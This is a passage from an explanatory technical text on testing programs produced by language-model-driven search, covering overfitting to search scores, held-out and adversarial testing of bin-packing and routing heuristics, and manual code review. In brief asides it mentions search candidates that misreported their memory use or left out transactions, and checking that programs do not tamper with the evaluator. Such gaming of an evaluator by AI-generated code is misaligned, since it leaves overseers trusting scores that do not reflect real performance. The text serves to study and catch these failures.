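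Other apparent overfitting comes from unreliable measurement. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier experiments with agents that write programs for past machine-learning competitions. Choosing each run's final program by its test score instead of its validation score raised the share of runs that earned a medal by 9 to 13 percentage points. That increase overstates the effect of overfitting, because choosing by test score also favors programs that scored well on the test by luck.

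Hambardzumyan and colleagues then looked for the cause. When agents divided the data themselves and reported their own scores, their programs outranked an average of 56.8% of the human entrants after 24 hours of search and 56.3% after 72 hours. These figures rose to 71.8% and 76.0% when the researchers fixed one division of the data for all candidates, hid the answers and did the scoring outside the agents' reach. Choosing the final program on a separate selection set instead of the search set made little difference. They conclude that lucky splits and faulty scoring code caused most of the earlier decline, rather than fitting to particular data. They changed several things at once, so the experiment does not show how much each contributed. It suggests that a consistent evaluator should come first, and that a separate selection set matters less when the search set is large.

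The sign of a gap matters when comparing such results. *FML-bench* (2026), another benchmark for agents that do machine-learning research, defines the signed gap as the improvement on validation data minus the improvement on test data. A positive value is evidence of overfitting. The benchmark also reports the absolute gap, which ignores direction. Its average is above zero even for an agent that never overfits, because random differences in either direction add to it.

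Coding contests offer a harder test because they keep some inputs private. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) built EvoTrace, a collection of records from 121 search runs. For ten problems from the contest site AtCoder, they took each program that had set a new best score on the public tests and rescored it on the private ones. They counted a run as overfitting if its public score rose while its private score fell. Two of the four search systems overfitted on at least 30% of the problems. Overfitting occurred in nine of the 30 pairs of system and problem, and in three of those the loss exceeded 200 points on AtCoder's rating scale.

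On one problem, the systems OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve both improved their public scores, but on the private tests OpenEvolve gained 1,606 points and ShinkaEvolve lost 1,610. On another, three of the four systems overfitted. Six to nine problems per system are too few to rank the systems, but enough to show that the public score is a poor basis for accepting an individual program.

### New instances and new kinds of instance

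The margins above apply to new instances of the same kind as those in the held-out set. In *Beyond the Hype*, Sim, Renau and Hart (2025) tested c12 on both new lists of the same kind and new kinds of list. They also tested c14, a rule that FunSearch found for items with Weibull-distributed sizes, which resemble those in many real scheduling problems. The table gives the bins each rule used beyond a lower limit, which is the total size of the items divided by the capacity of a bin.

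| Test lists | Best Fit | Rule from the search |
|---|---|---|
| Sizes 20 to 100, 120 items | 5.81% | c12: 5.30% |
| Sizes 20 to 100, 250 items | 6.06% | c12: 4.19% |
| Sizes 20 to 100, 500 items | 5.37% | c12: 3.11% |
| Sizes 20 to 100, 1,000 items | 4.94% | c12: 2.47% |
| Weibull sizes, 1,000 items | 4.63% | c14: 3.66% |
| Weibull sizes, 5,000 items | 4.14% | c14: 0.69% |
| Weibull sizes, 10,000 items | 4.00% | c14: 0.37% |

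The results on longer lists largely settle the doubt about c12's luck, because luck on 20 short lists would not produce a larger lead on longer ones. On lists of 120 items, the length it evolved on, c12 uses only about 0.5% fewer bins than Best Fit, which luck could explain. On lists of 500 items it uses 2.1% fewer, close to the 2.0% that Herrmann and Pallez measured on 1,000 lists of their own, and the lead grows further with 1,000 items.

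The researchers also tried to improve the numbers in c12 with a standard tuning tool, which made 5,000 evaluations on five lists of the same kind. The tuned version was worse than the original at every length, and on lists of 500 and 1,000 items it did worse than even Best Fit. With so few lists, the tool may have overfitted to them, or it may have failed to find numbers as good as FunSearch's.

Sim and colleagues then ran ten heuristics, five hand-designed and five found with language models, on 6,064 instances from 12 datasets, with bin capacities from 50 to 1.5 million. Best Fit ranked first overall, with 5.85% excess bins on average. c12 came second; it was not the sole best on any dataset, but it was close to Best Fit on most of them. c14 came last on every dataset, with an average excess of 113.21%, meaning that on average it used more than twice as many bins as the lower limit.

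One of the 12 datasets had Weibull sizes, with different settings from those in the search, and c14 came last on it too. So the name of a distribution isn't precise enough to describe the inputs a program handles well. The overall ranking gives the 12 academic datasets equal weight, but no user packs that mixture of items. The first table matters more to a user whose items resemble those in it.

A program's results on the problems used in the search may not predict how it will do on new ones. In *Multi-Task Evolution for Zero-Shot Cross-Problem Generalization Using LLMs*, Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied rules for routing delivery vehicles. Each search used only ten instances of each of four problems, and each problem had one extra constraint, such as delivery times. They then tested the rules on 1,000 larger instances of each of these four problems and of 12 others, most of which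 combined several constraints.

The researchers compared the rules with the simple rule of always driving to the nearest customer the constraints allow. On the four familiar problems, rules from two search methods, EoH and HSEvo, produced routes 3.9% and 4.0% shorter than the simple rule's. On the 12 new problems, EoH's advantage fell to 0.8% while HSEvo's rose to 4.7%, a difference that did not show on the familiar problems. The researchers' own method, which evolves rules on several problems together, kept an advantage of more than 6% on both groups. However, the new problems were similar to the familiar ones, and fixed code enforced the constraints for every rule.

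A program that works well on new data can still do poorly on a new task. Seleznyov and colleagues' claim-checking programs worked well on claims from eight unfamiliar datasets, but many did worse than simple existing methods when used to rank whole answers by quality.

### What counts as one test of a policy

When testing a policy, each episode counts as one test, where an episode is a complete run from a starting state to the end. The steps within an episode depend on each other, so a thousand episodes of 500 steps are a thousand tests, not half a million. Repeating an episode from the same starting state adds no information unless the policy or the simulator involves chance. If the simulator does, a new random seed gives a new test.

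The claim also determines what to sample. Suppose a robot completes 3,000 episodes without a collision, with 300 seeds in each of ten buildings. By the rule of three, we can be 95% confident that it collides in fewer than about 0.1% of episodes in those buildings. But only ten examples support the claim that it will be safe in a new building, and at the same confidence level it could still fail in about a quarter of all buildings.

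*Heuristic Learning for Active Flow Control Using Coding Agents* defines a controller's score as an average over environments and seeds. During the search, the agents tested controllers on fixed seeds. The surviving controllers then went through further validation with unseen seeds, longer episodes and other environments. Unseen seeds test for overfitting to particular random events, while the other changes test whether the controller works under new conditions.

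Researchers tested a controller that reduces the drag on a cylinder by blowing jets into the flow around it. They extended its episodes from 80 steps to 400 without changing the code. It stayed stable throughout, as did one of two neural-network controllers tested alongside it. The other network performed well for the original 80 steps but lost stability shortly afterwards. Running more seeds at 80 steps could not have revealed this failure.

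The cylinder controller did badly when the flow itself changed. It scored −0.618 when the researchers moved it unchanged from a Reynolds number of 100 to 250, where the flow is faster or less viscous and harder to control. After a little more search under the new conditions, it scored 0.243. A controller for heat-driven flow lost less performance in a similar move, scoring 0.497 unchanged and 0.694 after adaptation. Once a search has used the new conditions to adapt a controller, those conditions are part of the search set, and the adapted controller needs new held-out seeds.

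### Programs meant for a narrow range

A program that fails on unfamiliar inputs may still be the right one to use. On long lists with the item sizes that c14 evolved on, Best Fit uses about 4% more bins than the lower limit, and c14 uses 0.37% more. A company that packs such lists has no reason to care how c14 does on 12 datasets it will never see. Sim and colleagues accept that there will always be a trade-off between specialists and generalists, but they want developers to measure it, given what a search costs. They cite an estimate of $800 to $1,400 for one FunSearch experiment. If a bin costs a dollar and the new rule saves 2% of bins, the search pays for itself after 40,000 to 70,000 bins, before counting the cost of checking the rule.

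To be used safely, a specialist program needs a stated range of inputs, which should be no wider than the held-out tests cover. For c12, this means bins of capacity 150 and lists of at least a few hundred items, with item sizes spread evenly from 20 to 100 and items arriving in random order. The tests don't cover a list whose sizes are all between 20 and 30, even though each size is within the limits, or a list sorted from large to small.

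Inputs can also drift out of the range once the program is in use, for example when a warehouse starts to sell smaller goods. Engineers can monitor this by comparing the sizes that arrive with those in the held-out set. For packing, they can also run each day's items through Best Fit in a simulation and count the bins it would have used. This takes very little computation and shows whether c12 still uses fewer bins. Nobody can rerun a day in a physical plant with a different controller, so engineers there have to rely on the inputs and on past performance.

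Daily checks need a stricter threshold than a single test. An alarm with a 5% chance of going off by luck each day will go off about once every 20 days even when nothing has changed. A stricter threshold, or a requirement of several bad days in a row, reduces false alarms but delays the response to real drift. If the program no longer beats Best Fit, the company can return to Best Fit at once and run a new search on recent lists, keeping some of them back to test the new program.

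## Adversarial testing: searching for inputs on which the program fails

Adversarial testing looks for the inputs on which a program does worst, whereas held-out tests measure how it does on typical inputs. Most methods are automated searches much like the one that produced the program, except that they vary the input and keep the inputs on which the program does badly. This search procedure is often called the adversary.

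### The worst-case gap

Let X be the range of inputs the program has to handle, P(x) its cost on an input x, and R(x) a reference cost on the same input. For c12 the cost is the number of bins. The adversary tries to find the largest relative gap,

W = max (P(x) − R(x)) / R(x), over all x in X.

Any adversarial instance gives a lower bound on W. If c12 uses 30% too many bins on one list, W is at least 30%, and a better search may still find a list on which c12 does worse.

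Random sampling is bad at finding rare failures. If one input in a million causes a failure, a test on 1,000 random inputs has about a 0.1% chance of including one. A search does better when small failures lead to large ones, because it can take an input that the program packs slightly badly and keep changing it until the program packs it very badly. If no smaller failures lead to the large one, a search may have little advantage over sampling.

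The adversary also needs a suitable reference to compare the program with. The lower limit in the earlier packing tables, total size divided by capacity, can be far below the number of bins any packing needs. If every item has size 76 and bins hold 150, the limit is about half the number of items. No two items fit in one bin, however, so even a perfect packing appears to use 97% too many bins. An adversary with this reference will return such lists, which are not evidence of a fault in the program. Using Best Fit as the reference avoids this problem, but the adversary will then miss lists on which both the program and Best Fit do badly. The true optimum is the best reference, when someone can compute it.

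### c12 outside and inside its range

Suppose every item has size 1 and bins hold 150. c12 fills the first bin until it holds 128 items and has 22 units free. Another item would leave 21 units, which scores 0.98, while an empty bin scores 0.99, so c12 opens a new bin. It does the same with every later bin, so it uses 150/128 times as many bins as necessary, about 17% too many. Herrmann and Pallez generalize this to any rule that leaves at least b units free in a bin of capacity c, except when an item fits very tightly. Small items can make such a rule use c/(c − b) times the optimal number of bins.

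Whether this counts against c12 depends on what it will be used to pack. FunSearch evolved it for sizes from 20 to 100, and someone who packs only such items can ignore the example, but someone who may one day receive a batch of tiny items can't. Writing down the allowed range before the search starts settles the question. Otherwise, people who like a program can dismiss each failure as unrealistic, and people who dislike it can always find some absurd input that breaks it.

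c12 can still fail when all sizes are between 20 and 100. If every size is between 65 and 71, for example, any two items fit in one bin and leave between 8 and 20 units free. c12 scores all such placements below 0.99, so it gives every item its own bin and uses twice as many bins as it needs. Best Fit packs such a list into the fewest possible bins.

c12 does even worse on a slightly more carefully designed list, in which 600 items of size 20 arrive first, followed by 1,200 of size 65. The best packing uses 600 bins, each holding one small item and two large ones. c12 packs the small items six to a bin and gives each large item its own bin, using 1,300 bins, or 2.17 times the optimum. Best Fit needs 686. c12's ratio on this list is therefore higher than Best Fit's worst-case bound of 1.7.

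If sizes are independent and spread evenly from 20 to 100, the chance that all 120 items in a list fall between 65 and 71 is less than 1 in 10¹²⁷. No feasible amount of random testing would find such a list. But real items often don't arrive independently, and one customer who orders 500 identical boxes of size 68 is enough to cause the failure.

Because of such lists, c12's stated range needs to include the mixture of sizes, their order and the length of the list. If a user can guarantee that sizes are independent and evenly spread, the lists above effectively fall outside the range, and the adversary can vary little besides the length. It can still find failures, since Herrmann and Pallez saw Best Fit beat c12 on average on lists of fewer than 90 items.

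### Solving for the worst input

A person can construct these bad lists from c12's table in a few minutes. Longer programs usually need a computer search, and the most systematic approach is to treat the search as an optimization problem. Engineers describe the heuristic with equations and constraints, leaving the input unknown, and a solver looks for the input that maximizes the gap. Tools that do this are called heuristic analyzers.

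For c12, the unknowns would be the item sizes and an alternative packing of the same items. The constraints would keep the sizes within range and force each item into the bin that c12 would choose. The solver would then maximize the difference between c12's number of bins and the alternative's. It needs no separate step to find the optimal packing, because the difference is largest when the alternative uses as few bins as possible. If the solver runs to completion, it proves that no list of that length has a larger difference, which sampling can't do. This is usually impractical for long lists, because the number of possible packings grows too fast.

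*Robust Heuristic Algorithm Design with LLMs* (Karimi, Rouhana and colleagues, 2025) applies one such analyzer, MetaOpt, to a rule that Microsoft has used to route traffic through its network. The rule sends each small demand along its shortest path and then finds the best routes for the rest. It does badly when many small demands share a bottleneck with a few large ones, because the small demands take the capacity first. The paper cites earlier work in which demands like these reduced performance by 30%.

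Their system, Robusta, feeds such failures back into the design of new heuristics:

1. MetaOpt and a companion tool, XPlain, find regions of the input space where the original rule does badly.
2. XPlain records how the rule's decisions there differ from the optimal ones.
3. A language model turns the failures and differences into short suggestions for improving the rule.
4. A search like FunSearch writes a separate heuristic for each region, guided by the suggestions and the worst failures.

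The third step was itself useful. In a one-step comparison, giving the model short suggestions led to better heuristics than giving it the raw failures and explanations, which made the prompt much longer.

The main experiment compared Robusta with FunSearch on 1,500 held-out inputs, using a network of 20 nodes and 30 links and dividing the failures into five regions. The worst gap for FunSearch's heuristics was 14% of the original rule's, compared with 0.5% for Robusta's. The average gap was 2.07% of the original's for FunSearch and 0.01% for Robusta. The two systems' heuristics took about the same time to run.

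However, MetaOpt needs a mathematical model of the heuristic it tests, and the language models could not supply one for the code they wrote. The researchers therefore searched for bad inputs only once, against the original rule, and reused those inputs throughout. The 0.5% shows that the new heuristics fixed the old rule's failures, but they may have other failures that nobody has searched for. The improvement may also be smaller on other networks. On a network of 196 nodes, the original rule's worst gap was 46%, and a heuristic designed on a smaller network reduced it only to 27%.

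### Staying close to known data

An unrestricted adversarial search may spend time on inputs that no user will ever send. *RAISE* (Liu, Figalli and colleagues, 2026) limits the search to inputs within a small distance ε of a few known instances. For bin packing, the known instances are five lists of items with Weibull-distributed sizes. The distance between two lists is the average difference between their size distributions, size by size.

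The method describes each candidate distribution with 18 numbers, which mix and adjust nine basic shapes, such as mostly small items or two separate peaks. After every five rounds of writing heuristics, an evolutionary search adjusts these numbers to find the distribution on which the current best heuristic wastes the most space. If a candidate lies too far from all five known lists, the method moves it back to the edge of the allowed region. The method then adds the worst list to the search set and rescores every heuristic.

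Liu and colleagues tested the results on 60 datasets drawn from five other kinds of distribution. On lists of 5,000 items with bins of capacity 200, heuristics from EoH, a search without an adversary, wasted 4.78% on average. Best Fit wasted 1.95% and RAISE 1.67%. On lists of 1,000 items, Best Fit was slightly better than RAISE at three of the four capacities.

Liu and colleagues tried four values of ε, and the 1.67% comes from the value that did best on these test lists. With the other three, RAISE wasted between 1.93% and 2.86%, and only one of them beat Best Fit, narrowly. Some of the reported lead over Best Fit may therefore be luck. The improvement over EoH is much less likely to be luck, because all four values beat it easily.

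Across all sizes and capacities, the full method wasted 1.95%, and removing the adversarial search raised this to 3.60%. Keeping the search but removing the distance check barely changed the waste, at 2.01%, while skipping the step that moves candidates back to the edge raised it to 5.96%. The descriptions of these last two changes overlap, so it is unclear how much the distance limit itself contributes.

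These results also concern average waste on new distributions, not the worst case. The inner search uses only eight candidates and four generations at a time, so much worse lists may well exist within the allowed distance. The distance may be the most useful part of the method for a reviewer, who can use it to state an allowed range precisely from only a few typical inputs.

### Programs that write hard instances

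An adversary can also search for a program that produces the bad input. This helps because bad inputs often have a simple pattern. One line of code can make 1,000 items of size 68, but a search that adjusts 1,000 sizes one at a time may never find that input.

*The Art of Being Difficult* uses FunSearch to find inputs on which well-known heuristics perform badly. For bin packing, it tested Best Fit when an adversary chooses the item sizes but the items arrive in random order. The evaluator ran each candidate program to get a list of sizes, shuffled the list 10,000 times, and divided Best Fit's average number of bins by the optimum. The highest ratio known before was 1.3. Over 30 trials, an ordinary local search on lists of 13 numbers reached 1.478, and FunSearch reached 1.497.

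Local search ended with 13 unrelated numbers, while FunSearch's program produced seven copies of one size, five of another and two single items. The researchers could see a pattern in the second result, which they simplified to m items of size m + 1 and m + 1 items of size m, with bins of capacity m(m + 1). For m = 6, this means six items of size 7, seven items of size 6, and bins of capacity 42.

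The best packing puts each size in its own bin and fills both bins exactly. No mixture of the two sizes fills a bin exactly, so once Best Fit mixes them, it needs a third bin. In a random order, mixing becomes almost certain as m grows, which proves that the ratio can get arbitrarily close to 1.5. This still leaves a gap between 1.5 and the upper bound of 1.7. The result also comes from lists that fit into two bins, where one extra bin is a 50% increase, so a user with long lists can learn very little from it.

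Programs had a much larger advantage on another problem, in which the researchers looked for inputs that make a classic knapsack algorithm build huge intermediate results. Local search found an input whose intermediate result was 1.93 times the size of the final one, while FunSearch found one with a ratio of 647. But on one clustering problem, FunSearch failed even to reproduce the known bad inputs.

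### Letting programs and instances evolve together

Robusta's adversary attacked only the original rule. In co-evolution, the adversary adapts as the program changes. One population contains heuristics, the other contains instances or programs that generate them, and each improves by exploiting the other's weaknesses.

*Game-Theoretic Co-Evolution for LLM-Based Heuristic Discovery* (Ke, Li and colleagues, 2026) sets up adversarial testing as a game between solvers and generators. A solver's loss is its average gap on a generator's instances, and the generator gains the same amount. In each of eight rounds, the method plays every solver against every generator and computes the best mixture for each side. A language model then writes a new solver meant to do well against the current mixture of generators, and a new generator meant to produce instances on which the current mixture of solvers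 does badly. The method adds both to their pools and keeps all the earlier solvers and generators.

In one round, the dominant generator produced lists whose early items packed easily but left gaps that later items could not fill. The next solver packed some early items less tightly to leave more usable space for later ones. The table shows the excess over the reference number of bins for the resulting heuristics, for Best Fit, and for EoH, which uses the same program search but a fixed source of instances.

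| Test lists | Best Fit | EoH | Co-evolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three items fill each bin exactly, random order | 12.66% | 12.11% | 7.11% |
| Hard28 benchmark, random order | 8.45% | 8.40% | 8.06% |
| Hard28 benchmark, smallest items first | 40.02% | 40.02% | 12.45% |
| Weibull sizes | 1.75% | 1.56% | 1.20% |

The benefit is largest where the instances have a structure that defeats simple rules, and there is almost none on Hard28 in random order. Keeping the old opponents also helped. On the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities, Ke and colleagues tested a version that kept only the latest solver and generator, and it beat EoH but not the full method. Without the old opponents, the two sides can cycle, with new solvers failing on attacks that earlier ones had learned to handle.

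The game also depends on its reference values. Where the optimum was unknown, the researchers used a lower bound on the number of bins, or the best routes another solver had found in a fixed time. These estimates add noise to the scores and can reward a generator for finding instances where the reference is poor rather than instances where the solver performs badly.

*MOSAIC* (Gungordu, Xiong and Fekri, 2026) divides the space of instances into a grid by measurable features, such as how the distances between cities vary. Each cell stores a specialist heuristic and up to three instances. The method repeatedly takes two heuristics that do well in distant parts of the grid and evolves instances on which one beats the other by as much as possible. These instances show where each heuristic is weak, and a language model uses that information to write new specialists.

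This works well for finding hard instances. On MOSAIC's travelling salesman problems with 50 cities, five traditional heuristics produced routes that were on average 182% longer than the best ones. The gap was 148% on instances from an earlier method that also aims for variety, and 141% on instances the language model wrote directly, without the evolutionary loop. MOSAIC's instances filled 33% of the grid, compared with 25% for the earlier method.

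Keeping the starting instances fixed had a smaller effect on the heuristics. When Gungordu and colleagues did this, the average gap of the final heuristics rose from 9.57% to 10.24%, so most of the method's strength must come from its other parts, including the specialists. Those gains also depend on running several heuristics on each problem and keeping the best answer, which is impossible for an online rule like c12 that has to place each item as it arrives.

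### Searching for plain errors

All of these methods look for poor performance. A program may also crash, return an invalid answer or compute the wrong result, and programmers have older tools for finding such errors.

Property-based testing starts from a statement that should hold for every input, such as "every item is in exactly one bin, and no bin is overfull". A tool generates many inputs, checks the statement on each, and shrinks any failing input to a smaller one that still fails, so a person can see what went wrong.

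Some of the most useful properties to test relate two runs of the program. For example, doubling all the sizes and the capacity should not change a packing, because the problem is the same in different units. Best Fit passes this test, but c12 fails it. When bins hold 150, c12 gives each item of size 65 its own bin. When bins hold 300, it packs items of size 130 in pairs, because the second item leaves 40 units, which is above c12's threshold of 21. A warehouse using c12 could therefore halve its number of bins by switching from centimetres to half-centimetres.

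Fuzzing repeatedly makes random changes to valid inputs and runs the program on them, usually to check for crashes. Many fuzzers keep any input that reaches a new part of the code and build on it, which leads them to branches that ordinary inputs rarely reach. Fuzzing suits errors like the double free in the cache experiment. A fuzzer that sent deletion requests, together with a tool that reports memory errors, would have had a good chance of finding it, but one that only varied the recorded traffic would have missed it, as the evaluator did.

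Differential testing runs two programs on the same inputs and compares their outputs. It suits GPU kernels, which usually have a slow but reliable version to compare against, as long as the test allows for rounding differences. It doesn't directly suit heuristics, because two packing rules can both be correct and still place items differently.

Even without a reliable version, disagreement is informative. Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2026), in *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*, had language models write several programs independently from one description and compared their outputs. If a task has one right answer and two programs disagree, at least one of them is wrong. The chance of a disagreement is therefore at most the chance that the first is wrong plus the chance that the second is wrong, so

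P(two programs disagree) ≤ 2 × P(one program is wrong).

If pairs of programs from the same model disagree on 20% of inputs, that model's programs are wrong at least 10% of the time on average. The disagreement rate gives no upper limit on their error rate, because programs that make the same mistake agree with each other.

The researchers tested 16 models on two collections of short Python tasks, with ten programs per task and 1,000 fuzzed inputs. Disagreement between the programs revealed 69% of the tasks with errors in one collection and 66% in the other. On tasks where no disagreement appeared, the average error was still 19% in the first collection and 5% in the second, compared with 30% and 11% across all tasks.

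Adding programs improved detection more than adding inputs did. With GPT-4o, one of the models, Valentin and colleagues raised the detection rate on the first collection from 72% to 81% by going from 10 programs to 50, but only from 68% to 74% by going from 100 inputs to 10,000. If the program being tested was found by search, the comparison programs should come from outside that search. Candidates from the same run often descend from the same parents, and if they have all inherited the same shortcut, they will agree on the wrong answer.

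### How much "no failure found" is worth

Suppose an adversary runs for a week and finds nothing. The program may be sound, or the adversary may be weak. Let π be the probability, before the test, that the program has a serious failure, and let d be the probability that the adversary would find it. After a search that finds nothing, the probability of a failure is

π(1 − d) / (π(1 − d) + 1 − π).

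If the probability π that the program has a flaw is 30% before testing, and a strong adversary with a d = 90% chance of finding such a flaw finds no failure, the probability falls to 4%. With a weak adversary (d = 20%), it falls only to 26%, so the week of testing adds little evidence that the program is sound.

c12 shows how easily a weak search can reassure people. Sim and colleagues used an evolutionary method to create lists with sizes from 20 to 100, each of which one heuristic in their collection packed into fewer bins than all the others. On the 800 lists that other heuristics won, c12 always stayed within 5% of the winner, and within 2% on 77% of them. Someone could easily conclude that c12 never does much worse than its rivals in this range. Yet a list of identical items of size 68 makes it use twice as many bins as Best Fit.

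Sim and colleagues' search missed such lists because it was designed to map where each heuristic does well, so it stopped as soon as the chosen heuristic won by a single bin. It also drew the sizes evenly from the whole range and evolved only their order, so it would almost never produce a list with all its sizes between 65 and 71.

Engineers can measure d by planting known faults in copies of a program, running the adversary on each copy without hints, and counting how many faults it finds. For packing, they could change Best Fit so that it never leaves exactly 10 units free in a bin. On a list of items of size 70, the changed rule uses twice as many bins as it should. An adversary that misses this failure can't be trusted to find a similar one in c12.

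The number of planted faults limits what the result can show. If an adversary finds all 20 of them, we can be 95% confident only that it finds more than about 86% of faults of that kind. Faults that are easy to plant may also be easier to find than real ones. The search's history is a good source of realistic faults, because it may include candidates that misreported their memory use or left out transactions. Engineers should plant both performance failures and plain errors, because an adversary can be good at finding one and useless at finding the other.

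### Failures that go back into the search

Robusta, RAISE and the co-evolution methods all add the failures an adversary finds to the search set so that later candidates avoid them. This often produces better programs, but once the search has used an instance, doing well on it is no longer independent evidence that a program works.

Suppose engineers add lists of sizes between 65 and 71 to c12's search set, and the search produces a special rule that packs those sizes in pairs. The new program handles every recorded failure, but if the rest of the table is unchanged, it still does badly on items between 43 and 47. Three of these fit in a bin and leave between 9 and 21 units free. c12 does not allow gaps of that size, so the new program still packs these items two to a bin and uses 50% more bins than necessary. This failure has the same cause as the recorded ones, but retesting on those would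 not reveal it.

Engineers should still keep the inputs that caused old failures and test every new version on them, since a later change can bring a fixed problem back. To get evidence about the new program, they need to search it afresh for failures, preferably with a method that played no part in its design. If they fix the failures they find, they have another new program and must search again from the beginning.

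## Reading the code: what manual review can and cannot establish

The lists c12 fails on came from its table of scores. Anyone who notices that c12 never leaves a gap of 8 to 21 units can work out which items it will pack badly without running it. Other programs are much harder to predict from their code. c14 is shorter than c12, yet two specialists who read it line by line could not tell how it would pack a list.

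### Readable, predictable and understood

Calling a program "interpretable" can mean that it is readable, predictable or understood. A program is readable if a person can follow what each line does. It is predictable if that person can also tell what it will do on a new input without running it or tracing every step. It is understood if they can explain why it gives good results, and therefore when it will stop giving them. Someone who memorized c12's table could predict every placement without knowing why avoiding certain gaps saves bins, and so would have no reason to expect trouble on short lists.

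A reviewer can answer some questions as long as the program is readable. For example, c12 and c14 only compare numbers and calculate with them, so a reader can quickly confirm that neither opens a file or tampers with the evaluator. To judge the worst case from the code, the reader must be able to predict what the program will do. Judging how it will do on a new kind of input requires the reader to understand it.

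Romera-Paredes and colleagues wrote that FunSearch's programs "tend to be interpretable", and more so than raw solutions such as a long list of numbers. Herrmann and Pallez tested this claim on packing rules in a 2025 study, revised in 2026. Their standard is stricter than a comparison with raw solutions. They count a method as interpretable if a user can correctly and efficiently predict its results, and they also expect it to give people knowledge they can use elsewhere.

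### How c12 shrinks to two rules

c12 avoids gaps of 8 to 21 units because an empty bin, at 0.99, always scores higher. Six rows of the table cover those gaps, and a single row could replace them all. Whether one of the three scores of 0.98 is a typing error therefore makes no difference, because any number below 0.99 would give the same packing.

This holds only within c12's range. An item of size 129 or more leaves at most 21 units even in an empty bin, so the rows that looked useless would start to determine placements.

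Two rules remain. If the item would leave 7 units or fewer in some bin, c12 picks one of the tightest, much as Best Fit would. Otherwise it takes the first bin where more than 21 units would remain, as First Fit would, and opens a new bin if no open one qualifies. Herrmann and Pallez wrote these two rules as a separate program and ran it on 1,000 lists of 500 items. It used as many bins as c12 on 68.8% of the lists and never differed by more than one bin. The counts differ because c12 gives some gaps the same score, such as 4 and 5 units, while the simplified program always prefers the fuller bin.

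The simplified version also makes it easier to see why c12 works. c12 closes a bin only when little space is wasted, and otherwise leaves room for at least one more item. On a short list, many of the bins it keeps open will still be partly empty at the end, which would explain why Best Fit does better on lists of fewer than about 90 items. FunSearch scored c12 only on lists of 120 items, so the search scores did not reveal this weakness.

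### Why c14 stayed opaque

c14, the rule for Weibull-distributed sizes, packs bins of capacity 100 and consists of three lines of arithmetic. For an item of size s, the first line gives each bin with free space b the score

f = (b − c)²/s + b²/s² + b²/s³,

where c is the free space in an empty bin. The second line makes this score negative unless the item would fill the bin exactly. If c14 ended there, it would be easy to predict: it would choose a perfect fit if there was one, and otherwise it would nearly always open a new bin.

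The third line takes each bin's score and subtracts the score of the bin before it in the list. Suppose an item of size 50 arrives and can go into a bin with 60 units free, a bin with 90 units free, or an empty one. The table shows the scores when the program lists these bins in two different orders.

| Free space | Score after two lines | Final score, order 60, 90, 100 | Final score, order 90, 60, 100 |
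|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | −33.5 | −33.5 | −28.2 |
| 90 | −5.3 | 28.2 | −5.3 |
| 100 (empty) | −4.1 | 1.2 | 29.4 |

The item goes into the bin with 90 units free in the first order and into the empty bin in the second, although the packing problem is the same. A reader can trace any one decision like this with a calculator, but cannot predict which bins will be next to each other after thousands of placements.

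From this point on, Herrmann and Pallez relied on experiments. The last line favours bins that are nearly empty or that follow a fairly full one, so they compared c14 with Worst Fit, which puts each item into the open bin with the most free space. They compared the two rules item by item on a list of 50,000 items. When both used an open bin, they usually chose the same one, but c14 often opened a new bin where Worst Fit would not have. It did so mostly when Worst Fit's choice would have left less than about 20 units free.

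c14 therefore behaves roughly as follows. It uses a perfect fit if there is one, then the emptiest open bin that would keep more than about 20 units free, and otherwise a new bin. The number 20 appears nowhere in its code. It makes sense as a threshold because few items are small enough to fill a smaller gap: Herrmann and Pallez (2025), in *Interpretability of LLM-evolved heuristics*, the slides of a July 2025 talk, put the share of items below 20 at 8.4%. So c14 works on much the same principle as c12, but the researchers had to discover this as they would have for a program whose code they couldn't see. Their description is also only approximate, and c14 departs from it fairly often, as it does in the second order above.

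### A simpler rule with two thresholds

Herrmann and Pallez then turned the shared principle into their own rule with two thresholds, *a* and *b*. If an item would leave at most *a* units free in some bin, it goes in the bin with the tightest fit. Otherwise, it is placed by First Fit, Best Fit or Worst Fit among the open bins where at least about *b* units would remain. If there are none, it goes in a new bin.

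On c12's kind of list, the First Fit version with a = 5 and b = 24 used 0.71% fewer bins on average than c12 and 2.71% fewer than Best Fit. On c14's kind, the Worst Fit version with a = 1 and b = 21 used 0.12% fewer than c14 and 3.39% fewer than Best Fit. The researchers picked the best pair of thresholds for each kind of list, which may account for part of the 0.12% lead over c14, so that comparison is best treated as a tie. Many other pairs did nearly as well. All their experiments, including the tuning, take a few minutes on a laptop, and anyone with a different range of item sizes can repeat them. The rule shares c12's weakness on short lists.

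This is strong evidence that the searched programs were more complicated than they needed to be, but weaker evidence that the search was unnecessary. Herrmann and Pallez acknowledge that knowing a better rule than Best Fit existed may have helped them find theirs.

On their definition, c12 is fairly interpretable, but c14 and a rule they examined from the search method EoH are not. Three rules for one problem are too few to establish what FunSearch's programs "tend" to be. The milder claim that programs are easier to interpret than raw solutions may well be true, since a reader can delete a line of code to see what it does, which isn't possible with a list of numbers. The researchers were more hesitant in the 2025 slides, where they called such programs interpretable, but "not that easily?". For someone deciding whether to use a program, the lesson is that specialists may need many experiments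 to interpret even three short lines.

### A procedure for reading a searched program

The same work suggests a procedure for other programs.

1. Remove code that never affects the result. A coverage tool, which records which lines run, is not enough to find it. The middle rows of c12's table run all the time, but the bins they score never win. To check a suspect line, delete it and see whether every decision stays the same.
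2. Ablate what is left, which means removing one term at a time and measuring the change. In c14, b²/s³ is only 2% of the term before it when the item has size 50, so it is a natural place to start. If removing a term changes nothing, it may be useless, it may matter only on inputs outside the test lists, or another term may do the same job.
3. Plot the score against each quantity it depends on. A plot of c12 shows the dip between 7 and 21 units at a glance. c14's first line gives a clear curve too, but its final scores don't, because they depend on the neighbouring bin.
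4. Compare the program's decisions one by one with those of a familiar rule, and look for what the disagreements have in common. This revealed c14's threshold, although Herrmann and Pallez needed several attempts and describe only the successful ones.
5. Write down predictions for new inputs, including some at the edges of the range, and only then run the program.

In the last step, many decisions are easy to predict, even for a reader who wrongly believes that c12 is Best Fit. The reader should therefore count only decisions on which c12 and Best Fit differ, and take each from a separate list. If the reader then predicts 60 in a row correctly, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that they are wrong on fewer than about 5% of such decisions.

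The first step is likely to turn up unused or leftover code. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) compared code by developers with code by three language models. The models' code was generally simpler and more repetitive, but it contained more unused constructs and leftover debugging code.

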